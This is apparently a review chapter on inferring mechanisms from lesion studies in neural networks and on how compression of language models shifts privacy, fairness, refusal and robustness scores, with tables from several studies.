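The network, from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Half were concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". In the direct pathway, 32 units that represent a word's spelling connect to 10 intermediate units, which connect to 98 units that represent features of its meaning. Another 10 units, called clean-up units, exchange signals with the meaning units. Over several cycles, this loop turns a roughly correct meaning into an exact one. A second network of similar design then converts the meaning into sounds.

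Every word uses both the direct pathway and the clean-up loop, but Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words many more semantic features than abstract ones, on the theory that a tent has more fixed properties than a fact does.

Once the network could read all 40 words, Plaut and Shallice cut a random share of the connections at one of five sites. They did this 50 times for each site and each level of severity, and averaged the results. Some of those averages were:

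| Connections cut | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% of those from spelling to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to the direct pathway hurt abstract words more, and severe damage to the clean-up loop hurt concrete words more. Milder damage to the loop did not reliably affect either type more than the other.

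Plaut and Shallice explain this by how strongly each kind of word engages the loop. A concrete word switches on many features, which strongly drive the clean-up units, so the loop can correct the word's meaning even if the direct pathway delivers a poor version of it. An abstract word switches on few features and gets little help from the loop, so it depends more on the direct pathway. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. As they predicted, the clean-up units in the undamaged network settled close to fully on or fully off for concrete words and stayed around halfway for abstract ones. But they also predicted that abstract words, because they rely more on the direct pathway, would have better organised meanings than concrete words before the loop had acted, and their meanings were worse organised.

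These averages pass even the strict tests for more than one process. The scores cross, since the network with the 20% lesion is better at concrete words and the one with the 70% lesion is better at abstract words. They also form a reversed association, because both scores fall from the undamaged network to the 20% lesion, but from there to the 70% lesion the concrete score falls further while the abstract score rises. The network does have more than one process, a direct pathway and a loop, but it would be wrong to conclude that one handles concrete words and the other handles abstract words. Both kinds of word use both processes in different proportions, much like the two tasks that shared components M and N.

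### Equal lesions with unequal effects

The results so far are averages over 50 lesions, but a neurologist sees one patient at a time. Plaut also examined individual lesions of equal size, and their effects varied enough to cast doubt on conclusions from single patients. *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network* (Malharin and Magnuson, 2023) reports that random damage to either pathway could produce either kind of deficit.

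When Plaut and Shallice cut 25% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units, the network read about 71% of both concrete and abstract words on average. Each test used only 20 words of each kind. By a rough calculation that assumes each word survives or fails independently, about one lesion in nine would put concrete words at least 20 percentage points ahead, and another one in nine would put abstract words at least 20 points ahead. Two networks, one with each result, would form a double dissociation, although both had lost the same share of the same set of connections.

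Malharin and Magnuson looked for the effect in a simpler network, which maps the sounds of a word directly to features of its meaning. The meaning units also connect to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and damaged ten copies of each network at every level from 10% to 80%. Cutting connections between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every level. Cutting connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words, so even this network had become partly specialised. The test had only 20 abstract words, so chance errors on a few of them may explain some of the double dissociations.

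Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that chance variation of this sort could explain some of the double dissociations found in patients. Their network produces plurals of nouns and past tenses of verbs, and all words pass through a single layer of 200 units between input and output. They trained it on 3,226 forms, including 26 irregular plurals and 122 irregular past tenses. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of one trained network, removing a random 3% of the connections from each.

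The scores for regular past tenses formed a lopsided bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, a few did very little, and a few did a lot. Irregular plurals gave a similar curve with a different average. The two scores were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared irregular plurals and ruined regular past tenses, while others did the opposite. Pairing any lesion of the first kind with any of the second gives a double dissociation, even though all the lesions were equally severe and the network has only one route. Some lesions raised a score above the undamaged network's.

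Juola and Plunkett compare this to a neurologist in an emergency ward. Most people with head injuries have an unremarkable mixture of symptoms, but journals report the odd cases. If you draw 1,065 times from a normal distribution, the most extreme result will typically lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and someone who sees only that result cannot tell that it was a fluke.

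Juola and Plunkett's set-up probably exaggerated the spread. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular plurals right, so each of those 20 counted for five percentage points. They also chose the stage of training at which they expected the network to be most sensitive to damage, early on, when it had only just been exposed to its whole vocabulary and was making the most errors. A better trained network would probably give fewer extreme results, but enough lesions would still produce some.

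If a double dissociation is a fluke, it should disappear when one repeats both lesions many times and averages the results. Plaut and Shallice's contrast between the direct pathway and the clean-up loop persisted because the pathways play different roles.

### Do larger networks avoid the problem?

Nick Chater and John Bullinaria had reached a more reassuring conclusion in 1995, in work that Bullinaria reviews and extends in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). Small networks without modules often produced convincing double dissociations. As the networks grew and spread their processing over more units, these became single dissociations, in which damage impaired exceptions to a common rule more than items that follow it.

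Damage to small networks misleads because a single unit can have too much influence on an output. A unit adds up the contributions it receives, and the total determines its output. In Bullinaria's simulations, an output that should be "on" counts as correct if the total is at least 2.2. Suppose the total is 6. If 100 units contribute 0.06 each, the answer becomes wrong only after 64 of them are removed. But if three units contribute 8, 7 and −9, removing the first reduces the total to −2 and makes the answer wrong. That unit acts as a tiny module for whichever items happen to depend on it.

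Bullinaria therefore recommends checking the ratio of each contribution to the total. Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units (the units between input and output), but very few were in a network with 100. He found that avoiding these artefacts can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires. By that standard, Juola and Plunkett's 200 hidden units may have been too few for 3,226 words, given that Bullinaria's network had 100 for 220 items.

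The single dissociation remains in large networks because items that follow a rule reinforce one another during training, which puts their totals far above the threshold. Exceptions get less reinforcement, so their totals end up closer to it. Suppose the threshold is about 2.2, a regular item has a total of 10, and an irregular one has a total of 4. If damage halves all the contributions, the totals fall to 5 and 2, and only the irregular item fails. The regular item would also fail if the contributions shrank to less than 22%, but no amount of shrinkage would make it fail first. This is another example of the resource artefact, with the overall strength of the connections as the resource.

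Bullinaria and Chater tried four kinds of damage: removing hidden units, removing connections, shrinking all the weights, and adding random noise to all the weights. All four gave very similar results. With noise, the totals drifted up or down instead of shrinking steadily, but the items that started nearest the threshold still tended to fail first.

However, Bullinaria later found an exception to their conclusion. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular items appeared. Frequent practice also moves an item away from the threshold, so it can make up for irregularity. When the irregular items appeared roughly 30 times as often as the regular ones, the two influences were finely balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage destroyed mostly irregular ones. He compared networks that had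 lost hidden units with networks that had lost connections, at carefully chosen severities. This produced a double dissociation in which the scores crossed, even though the networks were fully distributed and had no modules.

This needed two balanced influences and two kinds of damage that act at different rates. Bullinaria points out that real languages contain a similar balance, so the balance may be less contrived than it seems. Rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, and the ones that survive are mostly common.

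The same confusion can make an effect appear reversed. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that regular verbs were more fragile than irregular ones in her network. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria reproduced her result by changing frequency alone. The extra training, rather than irregularity, had protected the irregular verbs. A language model may likewise have received different amounts of training on refusal and fairness, and a difference in fragility between them might reflect only that.

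### Damage before or during learning

All these networks had finished learning before they were damaged. Opposite deficits can also arise when something goes wrong during learning. McClelland and Lupyan show this with another past-tense network in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. An undamaged copy learned every verb. A copy that lost 80% of its connections before training learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. For a third copy, they left the connections intact but hid the regular ending in 60% of the examples, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the "d" in "loved". That copy learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions.

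This is a large double dissociation within one system. In one of the two cases, the system was intact and the fault was in the examples it learned from. McClelland and Lupyan admit that the simulation is too extreme to model any child realistically, because a hearing problem would affect some exceptions too.

Learning after damage can change the pattern as well. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and found only a small difference in how well it read different kinds of word. After they retrained it, the difference had become a strong dissociation. Bullinaria adds that retraining could turn a double dissociation into a single one, or the reverse, if frequency and regularity have opposing effects. Some engineers retrain a model after compressing it. Its scores then depend on both what compression damaged and what the model relearned, and may reflect the retraining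 data more than the original mechanisms.

### What the simulations settled

Bullinaria does not think that Plaut's network contradicts his own results. The direct pathway and the clean-up loop contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so unsurprisingly, damaging them has opposite effects. In his view, he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the two sites "modules". Jerry Fodor used that word for systems that are innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while Max Coltheart's definition requires none of those properties. Bullinaria suggests that dropping the word would reduce confusion.

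McClelland and Lupyan agree with Plaut that the network has no modules for concrete and abstract words. This is compatible with the fact that the network has parts with different functions, because none of those functions is "reading concrete words".

Chater had meanwhile become more sceptical. In 2003 he imagined two tasks that share all their machinery except for one minute component each. Damage to either one could abolish its task and leave the other perfect, so even the most extreme double dissociation is compatible with almost complete overlap. The components need not even be exclusive to one task. Javelin and shot put both use the whole hand but press on it in different places, so a javelin thrower and a shot putter may get different blisters, and each may then be able to do the other's event but not their own. Chater concluded that double dissociation is unreliable as a general method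 of discovering the structure of the mind.

His argument is convincing for single pairs of patients, but less so for large numbers of lesions. Suppose each task needs 1,000 components, of which 999 are shared, and a random lesion destroys one component. Of the 1,001 possible lesions, 999 ruin both tasks and two ruin only one. If the tasks shared nothing, every lesion would ruin only one. So one double dissociation is weak evidence about how much two tasks share, but the proportion of lesions that affect both can be much stronger evidence. This works only if the lesions are small and random, and compression usually damages the whole network at once.

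Davies is less worried by the simulations than Chater is. He thinks they only add to the list of possible explanations for a double dissociation, and he points out that people don't expect data in general to prove a theory.

The simulations show that one network can produce opposite deficits through different degrees of reliance, chance, or balanced influences that act at different rates. It is still unclear how often any of these misleads researchers who study a brain or a network with billions of weights, because the simulated networks were tiny and the researchers sometimes chose the settings to make dissociations likely.

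### Independent functions that share every neuron

The opposite error is to overlook a separation that exists. It is easiest to see with just two neurons. Suppose a network keeps track of two unrelated quantities, A and B. It could store A in one neuron and B in the other. But it could also turn this arrangement by 45 degrees, so that each neuron holds a mixture:

neuron 1 = (A − B) / √2 and neuron 2 = (A + B) / √2

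Nothing is lost, because later parts of the network can recover both quantities:

A = (neuron 1 + neuron 2) / √2 and B = (neuron 2 − neuron 1) / √2

If A is 4 and B is 2, neuron 1 has the value 1.41 and neuron 2 has the value 4.24. Different kinds of damage then have these effects:

| Damage | Recovered value of A | Recovered value of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 3 | 3 |
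| Neuron 2 set to zero | 1 | −1 |
| A's direction removed | 0 | 2 |
| B's direction removed | 4 | 0 |

Removing A's direction means subtracting the two neurons' average activation from each of them. This erases A and leaves B untouched, and removing B's direction does the reverse, so the two show a perfect double dissociation. But silencing either neuron corrupts both quantities, so someone who could only damage whole neurons would find no sign that A and B are independent.

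Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for hidden separations of this kind. They multiply a network's activations by a matrix and divide the result into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B, and one for everything else. They train the matrix so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. Then they set one block to zero, convert the result back into ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network. If the tasks are separable, zeroing either task's block should ruin that task and spare the other.

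They compare three types of matrix, each more flexible than the last. A permutation can only reorder the neurons, so it finds a separation only if the tasks use different neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activations, which would solve the 45-degree example. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew them, within a limit, which helps when the directions for A and B are not at right angles. For example, if neuron 1 holds A + B and neuron 2 holds B, no rotation gives each quantity its own axis, but subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers A.

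Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks, which pass their activations from one moment to the next, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. Their main comparison is between responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks that have no computation in common. They summarise each result with an index of double dissociation, which rises with selective impairment and falls with collateral damage.

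The answer depended on the function that converts a neuron's input to its output. In networks with the softplus function, whose output is always positive, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. In networks with the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, only 30% did, and earlier researchers had concluded that these networks had no modular structure. The index gave a different picture:

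| How the network was divided | Softplus index | Tanh index |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons assigned to the task they respond to most | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the neurons that seemed specialised for one task damaged the other task so much that there was no double dissociation. A computer search for a better division of the neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation raised it to 0.37, and general linear maps raised it to 0.47. The tasks were therefore at least partly separate, but along directions that spanned multiple neurons.

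This is good causal evidence, because Saha and colleagues removed something and measured performance on trials they had not used to find the directions. However, the separation is weaker in the tanh networks than in the softplus ones, and small differences in the index probably don't mean much. Every rotation is also a permitted linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation, but the softplus index fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with linear maps. This suggests that the search does not always find the best division, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the search is sensitive to its settings.

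They also found separable directions in models of images and language, but with a different kind of evidence. In the image models, they looked for one set of directions that represents content and another that represents style. They took an image, found its nearest neighbours along each set, and counted how many shared its content or its style. In one model, neighbours along the style directions were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours along the content directions. The ratio was 1.1 when the method could only reorder neurons.

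They did the same for language models, with grammar and meaning. In one small model, the nearest neighbour was a grammatical match only 6% as often when using the meaning directions as when using the grammar directions. With reordering alone, this happened 67% as often.

These tests show that the model represents grammar and meaning along different directions, but not that it uses them separately. Later layers might combine the two before producing any text, or might ignore one of them. Researchers could test this by removing the grammar directions and checking whether the model still handles meaning normally. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests of this type as a natural next step. Until someone does them, the recurrent networks provide much stronger evidence for functional separation than the language models do.

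### When a network repairs itself

A network can also compensate for the loss of a part, which makes it seem less dependent on that part than it was. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, call this self-repair. When they remove a component from an early or middle layer, later layers change what they do and partly restore the original output. This resembles the back-up strategies of patients, but it happens within a single run of the model, without retraining.

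Some self-repair may be mostly a side effect of rescaling. Most language models rescale each list of activations to a standard size before using it. Suppose that a model rescales every list to a Euclidean length of 10, and that two components each contribute (3, 4) to a list of two activations. The total is (6, 8), which already has length 10. If someone removes one component, (3, 4) remains, and rescaling turns it back into (6, 8). The removed component supplied half the total, but its loss has no effect on the output. In real models, rescaling rarely restores the total exactly, because other components usually contribute in other directions.

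Later layers may also respond to the missing content. In Deng's experiments, the models' late layers often overturned a wrong answer that the middle layers had favoured. A layer that corrects ordinary mistakes might also correct some of the mistakes that a lesion causes.

Self-repair, in which later layers make up for the loss of a component, can hide what the component does and also make two capacities that share it look separate. Suppose a component adds 3 points to a refusal score of 5, and a later layer adds 1 point. When someone removes the component, the later layer adds 3 points instead, so the score falls only to 4 and the component's contribution seems a third of its real size. Suppose the same component also adds 3 points to a fairness score of 5, but no later layer makes up for its loss. Fairness then falls to 2. A tester would probably conclude that the component serves fairness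 and has little to do with refusal, although it contributes equally to both.

Compression may be less open to this problem than removing a single component. A targeted lesion leaves the later layers intact, so they can compensate, whereas quantization damages them too. Compression could therefore reveal that a capacity is fragile where a targeted lesion would suggest that it is safe, but it would not show which component the capacity depended on.

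### Reading the damage in a language model

Quantization is most like Bullinaria and Chater's random noise, because it shifts nearly every weight by a small amount. Their results suggest that the behaviours nearest a threshold will fail first. Suppose a model refuses a typical harmful request by a margin of 1 point and prefers the fair answer to a typical question by a margin of 5. If quantization adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to both, it will reverse about 16% of the refusals and almost none of the fair answers. With a standard deviation of 3, it will reverse about 37% of the refusals and 5% of the fair answers. Refusal would appear to have a fragile mechanism of its own, even if the two capacities shared every weight. Researchers should therefore measure these margins in the full-precision model before inferring anything from which capacity fails first.

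The size of language models doesn't rule out the artefacts of small networks either. Those artefacts depend on how evenly contributions are spread across the network, and in large models the spread can be very uneven. AWQ reports that keeping just 1% of a model's weights at full precision avoided most of the harm from 3-bit quantization. If a few weights matter that much, damage to them could produce erratic dissociations like those in a network with 30 hidden units.

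A large study can also produce double dissociations by chance. Twenty compressed copies of a model make 190 pairs, and four capacities make six, so there are 1,140 combinations in which to look for a double dissociation. A few would probably turn up even if all four capacities had the same mechanism. It would help to repeat each type of compression with different calibration data, or with different random choices of what to prune, and to plot every result. Caramazza's warning against averaging patients with different damage still applies, but averaging many equivalent lesions of one model is a good way to tell a stable difference from one due to chance.

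A double dissociation that survives all this would still most likely mean that two capacities rely on some parts of the model to different degrees. That is weaker evidence than separate mechanisms would be, but it could be useful. In Plaut and Shallice's network, an engineer who wanted to preserve performance on abstract words would do best to protect the direct pathway, but could not assume that changes to that pathway would not affect concrete words.

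If two capacities decline together, there is even less reason to infer a shared mechanism. In the earlier example, two neurons hold mixtures of A and B. If rounding adds an independent error of the same typical size to each neuron, the recovered values of A and B also have errors of that size, because a rotation doesn't change the overall amount of noise. A and B then deteriorate at the same rate although they are independent. Pruning whole neurons would also harm both. Low-rank factorization can remove a direction and spare the neurons, but it chooses directions by their strength in a weight matrix, so it would separate refusal from fairness only if they happened to differ in strength.

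A researcher who suspects a hidden separation therefore has to look for the directions deliberately. Saha and colleagues could do this because they had two well-defined tasks and examples of each. It is an open question whether their method extends to more than two functions. For refusal and fairness, a researcher would need to find candidate directions on one set of prompts, remove each in turn, and test both capacities on new prompts. If removing the refusal direction left fairness intact and vice versa, the two capacities would be at least partly separable, however closely their scores had tracked each other under compression.

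## Does compression change privacy, fairness, refusal and robustness in different directions?

Compression often moves privacy, fairness, refusal and robustness scores in different directions, according to several studies since 2024 that measured more than one of these capacities in the same compressed models. But most of these differences could arise simply because compression made the model worse at recalling text or following instructions, so only a few are evidence of separate mechanisms.

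### Gains and losses from quantization

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama. They quantized the models with AWQ and with GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors as it goes, and used three methods to prune two of every four weights. They then scored the compressed models from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and robustness but not refusal of harmful requests.

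The scores hardly fell at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, no score of the Llama 2 chat model dropped by more than 5 points, and a few rose. GPTQ raised its score for recognising immoral actions from 54.1 to 76.3. It also made the model's income predictions fairer, shrinking the equalized odds gap between men and women by more than 20 percentage points when the prompt included 16 worked examples. The 8-bit copy looked fairer too, but only because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. Hong and colleagues note that such gains often occurred where the original model did badly, so part of the improvement may just reflect how much room the model had to improve.

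At 3 bits, the damage depended heavily on the method. The GPTQ copy lost about 8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but about 50 on avoiding toxic text and 30 on coping with unfamiliar kinds of input. Hong and colleagues attribute both of these larger losses to the copy no longer following instructions. It responded to about 80% of the prompts meant to draw out toxic text, despite instructions to avoid toxic content. When a task called for the label "positive" or "negative", it wrote "pos", "neg" or nothing. A separate test confirmed that it followed instructions very badly and that the 3-bit AWQ copy did much better. Two scores can therefore fall together just because both tests require a model to follow instructions.

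The results also depended partly on chance, as Hong and colleagues found when they repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit compression with three random samples of calibration data. With GPTQ, fairness varied between samples by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by up to 15 points at 3 bits. Among the 3-bit AWQ copies, a high score on unfamiliar inputs came with a much worse score on stereotypes. Two such copies could form a double dissociation even though the same method had damaged both to the same degree, much like the chance results in Juola and Plunkett's small network.

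### Less recall, more disclosure

Low-rank factorization has more consistent effects. Asante and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three methods that differ in how they choose which patterns to keep. This table compares the original with the three copies whose remaining singular values add up to half of the original total:

| Measure (lower is better) | Original | Compressed copies |
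|---|---|---|
| Memorised email addresses leaked | 1.91% | 0.02% to 0.35% |
| Personal details disclosed, no examples in the prompt | 5.67% | 42.42% to 56.58% |
| Personal details disclosed after examples of refusal | 3.33% | 25.13% to 29.21% |
| Personal details disclosed after examples of leaking | 33.53% | 29.47% to 32.61% |
| Accuracy lost to altered film reviews | 18.78 points | 13.46 to 30.16 points |
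| Accuracy lost to altered question pairs | 37.51 points | 9.94 to 13.59 points |
| Equalized odds gap in income predictions | 0.05 points | 0.07 to 16.67 points |

The compressed copies leaked far fewer memorised addresses. Asante and colleagues use a baseline of 3.99%, but that figure matches a version of the model they had tuned on mathematics. The plain model leaked 1.91%, which leads to the same conclusion. They attribute the drop to compression removing capacity that exact recall needs. If so, this kind of privacy improved only because the model forgot things. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 showed the same pattern, with leakage falling from 0.44% to nothing measurable.

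Details that someone had put into the prompt were another matter. In two of the three prompting conditions, the copies disclosed them much more often than the original did. Asante and colleagues argue that compression had damaged the model's ability to refuse. They start from the fact that a weight matrix can only produce outputs along its own singular directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and write the activation that triggers refusal as a sum of those directions:

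v = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

If compression keeps only the first k directions, the matrix can no longer produce the rest of the sum. Its best approximation to v has a squared error equal to the sum of λ² over the discarded directions. For example, if v has length 5, with 4 units along the kept directions and 3 along the discarded ones, the model loses 9/25, or 36%, of v's squared length. Heavier compression can only increase this loss. The loss may still be small, because it depends on how much of v lies along the weak directions, which Asante and colleagues did not measure.

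The refusal counts also fit this account badly. With no examples in the prompt, the original model declined only 2.42% of the requests, so lost refusals could add at most 2.42 points to disclosure, but disclosure rose by 37 to 51 points. When the prompt included examples of refusal, one of the more mildly compressed copies declined as often as the original, 49% of the time, but it disclosed details in 24% of cases, compared with 3% for the original. Something other than refusal must have changed. A damaged model that tends to repeat whatever is in its prompt would behave this way, but nobody has checked whether that happened here.

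The main model was the base version of Llama 2, which had no alignment training, so compression had few trained refusals to damage. The base model declined less than 0.5% of requests to complete email addresses, while the chat version declined 58% to 66%. When the base model refused after seeing examples of refusal, it was probably imitating them. Asante and colleagues did not compress the chat version or test any of their compressed models on harmful requests.

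Their explanation of the exception is more convincing. When the prompt contains examples of successful leaks, a model has to follow those examples to leak. Compression damages refusal, which should increase disclosure, but it also damages the ability to follow examples, which should reduce it. The results fit this explanation. The original model declined 33% of these requests and disclosed details in 34%, about half of those it did not decline. One compressed copy declined only 2% and disclosed details in 33%, about a third of those it did not decline. The two effects almost cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the disclosure rate would conclude that compression did very little.

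Robustness often improved, especially on question pairs. Asante and colleagues relate this to the condition number of a matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A high condition number means that the matrix amplifies some changes in its input far more than others, and earlier work links it to weak robustness. A matrix with singular values 10, 4 and 0.5 has a condition number of 20, and discarding the smallest value reduces it to 2.5. This may partly explain the improvement, but it doesn't account for the film reviews, where two of the three copies became less robust. On Qwen, compression reduced the accuracy lost to altered question pairs from 63 points to 0.02. A drop this large may not show real robustness, because a model that guesses has no accuracy to lose.

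Fairness got worse in two of the three compressed copies and barely changed in the third. The original model's fairness gap was close to zero, so it had almost no room to improve. Ethical judgement declined most. Without examples, accuracy at telling wrong actions from acceptable ones fell from 53% to about 13%. With examples, the loss was much smaller, and under milder compression two of the three copies did better than the original.

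### What averages hide

Quantization did less damage in the 2026 benchmark of small models by Lin and colleagues. They stored Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at 4 bits, using AWQ and GPTQ, and tested privacy, robustness and fairness. Their privacy tests measure whether a model judges the use of private information sensibly, not whether it leaks any. Of the 18 changes in score, 17 were smaller than 3 points. Because the lesion was too mild to make any capacity fail, it reveals little about mechanisms.

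Llama models were less stable. AWQ left the average score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 almost unchanged, at 63.3 instead of 63.2. But its fairness had risen by 13 points, its robustness had fallen by 8 and its privacy by 4. (The average also includes ethics, which fell slightly.)

Lin and colleagues also pruned three larger models in six ways each. Robustness fell in all 18 copies and privacy in 15, but fairness rose in 12 and fell in six. Gemma, a model from Google, had a particularly odd pattern when they pruned it with Wanda under increasingly strict rules about which weights could go:

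| Gemma 1.1 with 7 billion parameters | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9 | 44.7 |
| Any weights removed | 64.4 | 29.8 |
| Four of every eight removed | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Two of every four removed | 59.3 | 36.2 |

Robustness falls steadily, while fairness falls, rises and falls again. At face value, this is a reversed association. Both scores drop from the original to the first pruned copy, but from there to the last copy robustness drops another 5 points while fairness rises by 6. However, there is only one copy of each kind and no estimate of error, so the zigzag in fairness could be due to chance.

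The wider comparison by von Rad and colleagues covers 17 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Robustness closely followed general performance, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation with general performance was −0.04 for safety, 0.33 for privacy and 0.36 for fairness, and none of these differed significantly from zero. But with only 17 models, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.7, so the result does not show that fairness is independent of performance.

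The safety figure is misleading for another reason. It averages three tests, and pruning can lower one while raising the others. Pruning two of every four weights in Llama with Wanda reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 87% to 60%, but its overall safety score fell by only 4% because it became more resistant to jailbreaks and more willing to answer harmless questions. Refusal of plain harmful requests fell in all eight pruned models, and robustness nearly always fell too.

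Pruning again moved two measures of privacy in opposite directions in Llama. On the Enron emails, the same pruned copy disclosed the target address in 1.25% of cases, compared with 11% for the original, but its score for handling sensitive requests properly fell from 76 to 47. Low-rank factorization produced a similar pattern, and the drop in disclosure is again probably due to forgetting. Pruned copies of Qwen, however, disclosed as many addresses as the original or slightly more. The largest increase, from 3.5% to 6%, amounts to ten more disclosures in 400 cases and could be chance.

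Two distilled models, which their developers had pruned from Llama and then trained to imitate it, refused only 36% of harmful requests. That training used tens of billions of tokens, so the low refusal rate may reflect what the models relearned more than what pruning removed.

### Refusal can collapse while quality holds

Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats included several levels of GGUF, which is popular for running models on personal computers, and 11 combinations used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar tested each combination for refusal, bias, truthfulness and jailbreaks, and measured its text quality in three ways.

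In nine cases, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. The largest drop, 68 points, was in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 under GPTQ. Refusal also fell by 55 points in Microsoft's Phi-2 under GPTQ, and by 12 to 23 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral under AWQ and GPTQ. Only two of the nine cases used GGUF, both at 3 bits or fewer.

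The number of bits therefore mattered less than the method. Among the main 4-bit GGUF copies, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points as measured with the judge model, compared with 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. This is encouraging for a lesion study because it suggests that methods with the same nominal severity do different kinds of damage. But the GGUF copies also ran in different software, which might explain part of the gap if it formats prompts differently.

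Kadadekar also paired measures of quality with measures of safety and calculated each pair's correlation within each of six models. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is a good reason not to substitute quality measures for safety tests, but it is weak evidence that the two ever oppose each other systematically. If a pairing had no real relation, the signs for six models would be like six coin tosses, which come out mixed 97% of the time.

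To find out why some copies stopped refusing, Kadadekar examined the internals of 17 models: the six originals and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. There were four probes:

| What the probe measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How undecided the model is about its first token | No difference between copies that lost refusal unnoticed and the rest |
| Whether the refusal direction had moved | Hardly at all, in any copy |
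| Whether the model's confidence had shifted | No useful relation to the damage |
| Rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts | 1.39 times the error in other neurons |

The extra error in the fourth result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.000001), but it can't by itself explain why some copies stopped refusing, because it was just as large in copies that kept refusing. Neurons that respond strongly to a contrast may also have large activations in general, which would make their errors larger whatever their function. The three null results are not strong evidence either, because there were only 11 compressed copies to compare.

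Changes in how a copy opened its refusals tracked its loss of refusal better than the probes did. The more refusal a copy lost, the more varied these openings became (r = −0.78 between the change in refusal and the change in variety). This could help engineers decide which copies need a full safety test, but it is more a description of the failure than an explanation.

Kadadekar did not test privacy or robustness to inputs altered to cause mistakes. The paper also doesn't report bias scores for individual copies, so we can't tell whether the compressed copies that lost their refusals stayed fair. That comparison would have been the most useful for separating fairness from refusal.

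### The directions side by side

This table combines the five studies. "Better" and "worse" refer to the capacity, so less leakage counts as better privacy.

| Method | Privacy of memorised data | Handling of private information | Fairness | Refusal | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 4 to 8 bits | Mixed | Little change or slightly worse | Better or worse, depending on model and test | Anything from little change to much worse | Little change, but worse in some small models |
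| Quantization, 2 or 3 bits | *Not tested separately* | Little change | Little change or worse | Worse in some models | Mostly little change |
| Pruning | Better in Llama, little change in Qwen | Mostly worse | Better or worse, depending on test | Worse | Worse |
| Low-rank factorization | Better | Worse, except after examples of leaking | Little change or worse | *Not tested* | Often better |
| Pruning with distillation | Better in Llama, worse in Qwen | Worse | Worse in Llama, unchanged in Qwen | Worse | Worse in Llama, little change in Qwen |

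The lack of a refusal test under low-rank factorization is the most serious gap, because it leaves the clearest prediction of Asante and colleagues' theory untested. The theory predicts that a chat model will refuse less as compression discards more directions.

### Single and double dissociations

Low-rank factorization produces the widest contrast in the table, but it isn't a double dissociation, because no low-rank copy became worse at protecting memorised data while keeping its fairness intact. The gradual loss of stored detail alone could both reduce leakage and make judgements about people less accurate, just as the invented task C described earlier got easier as its resource shrank.

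The nine cases from Kadadekar are single dissociations between refusal and text quality. If the original models refused by only a thin margin, that would be enough to explain them.

Refusal and fairness make a better test because von Rad and colleagues report both for the same copies. Their fairness total is hard to interpret, but they also ran BBQ, the standard test of stereotyping. The figures below show the percentages of harmful requests refused and of BBQ questions answered correctly, and exclude the distilled models. SmoothQuant rounds activations as well as weights.

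| Compression | Llama: refusal | Llama: BBQ | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 79.2 | 91.0 | 83.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 87.1 | 76.1 | 89.4 | 84.6 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 88.7 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 78.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 87.3 | 56.8 | 89.6 | 72.6 |
| SparseGPT, any half | 80.1 | 51.0 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| Wanda, any half | 77.9 | 50.5 | 85.9 | 79.4 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four | 68.3 | 43.3 | 79.4 | 45.7 |
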